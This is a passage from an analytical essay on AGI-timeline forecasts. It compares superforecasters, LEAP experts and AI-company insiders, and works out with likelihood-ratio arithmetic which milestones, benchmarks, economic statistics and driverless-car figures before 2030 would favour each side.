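| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 50% (AI Futures Project) | 5%* | 91% | 34% |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | 40%* (company target) | 5%* | 89% | 39% |
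| End of 2028 | AI builds its own successor without human involvement | 60% (Jack Clark) | 10%* | 86% | 31% |
| End of 2028 | AI's help has doubled the pace of a leading lab's progress for a full year | 80%* | 40%* | 67% | 25% |
| January 2030 | Automated coder | 60% (Brendan Halstead) | 20%* | 75% | 33% |
| 2030 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 9% (XPT experts) | 1% (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90% | 48% |
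| End of 2030 | Expert panel judges AI progress "rapid" | 80%* (Dario Amodei's statements) | 13% (Karger and colleagues) | 86% | 19% |

Most of the figures inferred for the superforecasters are based on the 13% chance they gave the rapid scenario, in which AI systems doing research by themselves reduce years of work to months or days by the end of 2030. Clark's milestone covers only AI research, which makes it easier to reach than the whole scenario, but its deadline is two years earlier. If the superforecasters' true figure for the milestone were 5% instead of 10%, a reader who saw it met would be 92% confident in Clark's view. If the figure were 15%, the reader would be 80% confident.

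OpenAI named March 2028 as a target without giving a probability. Clark's forecast rises from 30% at the end of 2027 to 60% a year later, so it would be about 38% in March 2028. Amodei's remark that powerful AI would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030 suggests a probability of at least 90%. The table lists 80% because the rapid scenario also requires robots that can help in any home or factory.

The AI Futures Project's figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Halstead gave his 60% estimate in August 2026. By November, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is a harder milestone than an automated coder, so the group's current estimate is probably above 60%.

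METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share held, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI alone contributed a doubling (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Such a doubling would be only moderately informative, because someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can accept that AI will speed up research if she also thinks the remaining problems are very hard.

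The eight-hour row is most useful if the event doesn't happen. METR's trend reaches eight hours during 2027 even if the time horizon doubles only once a year, so a miss would be a serious problem for the early view. A success would be weaker evidence, because superforecasters half expect it by 2028.

The rows overlap as evidence, because an AI that could build its own successor would also meet OpenAI's target and make human coders dispensable. The likelihood ratios are 60 ÷ 10 = 6 for Clark's milestone, 8 for OpenAI's target and 3 for the automated coder. Multiplying them gives 144, which would make the reader more than 99% confident in the early view, even though one development had caused all three successes. She should count related successes like these once, using the row whose probabilities she trusts most.

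### What programming can't settle

Superforecasters' own forecasts imply that AI will do very well at programming before 2030. They gave a 45% chance to Karger's slow scenario for the end of 2030, in which AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Yet in LEAP they expected AI to complete METR's eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028. If those tasks resemble freelance jobs, AI would meet the slow scenario's standard for programming about two years early.

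The two forecasts may still be consistent, because METR's tasks are more neatly defined than most paid work, the surveys were a few months apart, and the scenarios also cover robots, writing and science. Most of the developments that would count against the superforecasters are outside software. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. It also writes a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates the contract for it.

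LEAP's panel plans to vote on similar scenarios at the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid", and the average member of the public expected 26%. As titotal pointed out, these are forecasts of votes, not probabilities of rapid progress. If Amodei is right, nearly everyone should choose "rapid", so even a 50% share would fall well short of his prediction.

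### The tournament questions due in 2030

The XPT's next group of questions resolves in 2030. Apart from the Bostrom question, the most direct one about AGI is when the first publicly known system will meet the tournament's four tests for advanced AI. The typical AI specialist gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2029, and the typical superforecaster gave it a 5% chance by 2035. A system that passed before 2030 would surprise both groups, but superforecasters more. If no system passes, that may only mean that nobody tried the exact combination of tests.

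The Forecasting Research Institute also lists questions on American spending on computer research, the share of American output from software and information services, and labour-force participation across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures should be a better measure of AI's economic effects than of its abilities.

Questions about the cost of green hydrogen, the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, and wind and solar power also resolve by 2030. On the climate questions that have already resolved, superforecasters' cautious forecasts were more accurate than experts' optimistic ones. If that happens again while AI advances quickly, superforecasters' error on AI will look like the result of applying a generally good habit to an unusual case.

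The 2030 results will also show how accurate forecasters are over five to eight years, which the original tournaments couldn't. The institute plans to check whether the people who forecast well at that range also did well over two or three years, and whether they hold different views about risks later in the century. If short-range skill carries over to eight years, readers will have more reason to trust superforecasters about 2047. If it doesn't, they will have less reason to trust them about AGI, whatever AI has done by 2030.

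### Observations that no longer help

New benchmark records will do little to show which side is right, because both sides now expect them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it, and reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on a very hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose the early view gives another year of large gains a 95% chance and superforecasters give it 90%. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the early view should move up to 51% if the gains come. If they don't, she should drop to 33%, because a stall is twice as likely on the superforecasters' view. She can ignore most new records but should take notice if scores stop rising on a test that still has room for improvement.

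Confirming the Navier–Stokes proof would not help settle the disagreement either, at least between superforecasters and experts, who gave similar forecasts for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that fluid motion under the equations can break down in a finite time, and links to a formal version of the proof in Lean. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and another model then took 17 hours to write the Lean version. If mathematicians accepted the proof, that would refute the claim that language models can only recombine known techniques. But a forecaster who thinks AI will struggle with long, messy jobs could accept the proof without changing her AGI date.

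OpenAI and Anthropic have already passed LEAP's revenue forecast, so it can no longer serve as a test. The panel's data-centre forecasts won't separate the groups either. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts of large data-centre capacity worldwide by the end of 2030 and experts expected 92, a difference the Forecasting Research Institute found was not statistically significant.

### Separating capability from diffusion

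Economic statistics show how much AI has changed the economy, so a capable machine that few firms use will barely affect them. Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters to forecast several of these statistics, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario. They included growth in *total factor productivity* (the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain) and the *labour-force participation rate* (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one).

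| US measure | Period | Superforecasters' median | Same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Average, 2025–2029 | 2.5% a year | 3.7% a year |
| Total factor productivity growth | Average, 2025–2029 | 1.0% a year | 2.0% a year |
| Labour-force participation | Start of 2030 | 62% | 59% |

Productivity growth shows the largest relative change. A gain of one point a year would exceed the roughly 0.65 points added by the IT boom of the late 1990s. But five-year averages react slowly, so a burst of growth that began in 2029 would hardly show. If output grew 2.5% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 4.5% in each of the next three years to average 3.7%.

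A three-point fall in participation would mean about eight million fewer Americans in the labour force, out of roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over. But participation was already falling as the population aged, and the middle 80% of economists' combined forecast for 2030, which assumes no particular scenario, runs from about 57% to 65%. Participation of 59% would therefore be weak evidence of rapid AI progress. Faster economic growth together with falling participation would be stronger evidence, because an ageing population or a recession would normally slow growth.

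Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so by May 2030 at the latest. Because he said "could", a lower figure wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but they are reflected in lower labor force participation. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Neither forecast gives a date for AGI, but a large fall in white-collar employment during strong economic growth would be hard to explain without very capable AI.

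LEAP's forecast for work hours tests only adoption. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a 25% chance of 9% or less and a 25% chance of more than 28%. Growth at a constant rate from 5.7% at the end of 2025 to 18% in 2030 would reach about 9% at the end of 2027, which is a useful checkpoint. A higher figure then would show that firms and workers were taking up AI faster than the panel expected, but AI that assists with many jobs might still be unable to do any of them alone.

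To separate capability from diffusion, someone would have to measure whether AI can do whole remote jobs, from the first instructions to work the client accepts. Researchers could take several hundred real contracts in fields such as bookkeeping, customer support and legal research, and give an AI the same instructions, files and deadlines as a human contractor. Clients would judge the results without knowing who produced them. The trial would have to cover every mainly non-physical occupation and apply the panel's limits on skill and cost to settle whether AI had met LEAP's definition of AGI.

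If AI passed such a trial in 2029 while productivity and participation stayed near the superforecasters' overall forecasts, insiders would have been right about AI's abilities, and people who expect slow adoption would have been right about its economic effects. If AI failed the trial on a large share of ordinary jobs, the superforecasters' late date would look better, even if AI had solved many mathematical problems. Economic statistics alone might not distinguish these cases.

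Very small, valuable companies would be a sign that AI was capable and had customers. LEAP asked when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median superforecaster said the end of 2033 and the median expert the end of 2032, and both gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Sam Altman has predicted ten-person companies worth $1 billion "pretty soon". Investors might value a tiny start-up that highly because of its founders' reputations, so its sales would be better evidence than its valuation.

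### Superforecasters against LEAP's experts

Events by 2030 will provide little evidence about which of these two groups has the better AGI date, because their median dates are only three years apart. But they disagree sharply about driverless cars. LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
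|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 8% to 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Above 20% | 50% | 25% |

These probabilities come from the medians of each group's quartile forecasts, so they only roughly describe a typical member. A share above 20% would favour the experts two to one, a share below 8% would favour the superforecasters two to one, and anything in between would favour neither. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. If it doubled every year, it would reach about 17% by late 2030, so the superforecasters evidently expect growth to slow.

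On long programming tasks, by contrast, superforecasters expect faster progress than experts. They therefore seem more cautious about technology that needs vehicles, permits and public trust than about software. If they are right about driverless cars, that would support their judgement about how quickly technology spreads, but it would be very weak evidence about when AI will match professionals at office work.

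### Pauses, shortages and unreliable tests

A long pause could delay AI's progress and make the early view look wrong about the technology. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That didn't count as restricting a first release, because the models were already on sale. Restrictions on release let a company keep improving its models internally, so Clark's milestone could still happen on time.

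If the pause stops training, a reader should ask what each side would have predicted had it known. Suppose a year's halt would have cut Clark's probability from 60% to 30% and the superforecasters' from 10% to 5%. If Clark's prediction then failed, the reader's confidence in his view would fall from 50% to 42%, rather than to 31% as it would without a pause. So that pauses don't excuse every missed date, forecasters should agree in advance on what counts as one, such as six months in which the leading companies train no new top model. The pauses of 2026 would not meet that standard.

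Shortages of computing power or electricity should be treated differently. Some LEAP panellists who forecast slow progress expected energy to be the main bottleneck, so a shortage that held AI back would confirm part of their reasoning. Insiders couldn't fairly exclude it, because a forecast of early AGI already assumes enough chips and power. Data-centre capacity would give early warning of a shortage. Large data centres had 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and growth at a constant percentage rate to the experts' forecast of 92 in 2030 would put them at about 58 at the end of 2027. If capacity were much lower than that and AI progress had slowed, a shortage would be a likely cause. A reader would then expect progress to recover as new capacity opened, which may bring her AGI date forward again.

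An eight-hour result could be missing because METR hasn't measured the relevant models, even if AI has advanced that far. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure new models late or skip some releases. If there is a 20% chance that METR won't have published a suitable measurement by the end of 2027, the absence of an eight-hour result would lower confidence in the early view to 29% rather than 14%. The 14% still applies if a model has been measured and has fallen short.

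Companies can also raise a model's score on a famous test by training it on similar problems, without improving it as much at paid work. New, unpublished tasks reduce this problem. A trial on real contracts reduces it further, though companies could still train heavily for the kinds of job it included.

Milestones that a company judges for itself are the least reliable. OpenAI sets the standard for its own automated AI researcher, and it has reasons to announce success. Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI would declare the target met even if the system fell short of what outsiders would accept. The chance of an announcement by March 2028 would be 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% on the early view and 5% + 0.3 × 95% = 33.5% on the superforecasters' view. An announcement would raise the reader's confidence in the early view from 50% to only 63%, whereas independent confirmation would raise it to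 89%. Outside researchers can supply that confirmation only if the company lets them inspect the system and publish their evidence.
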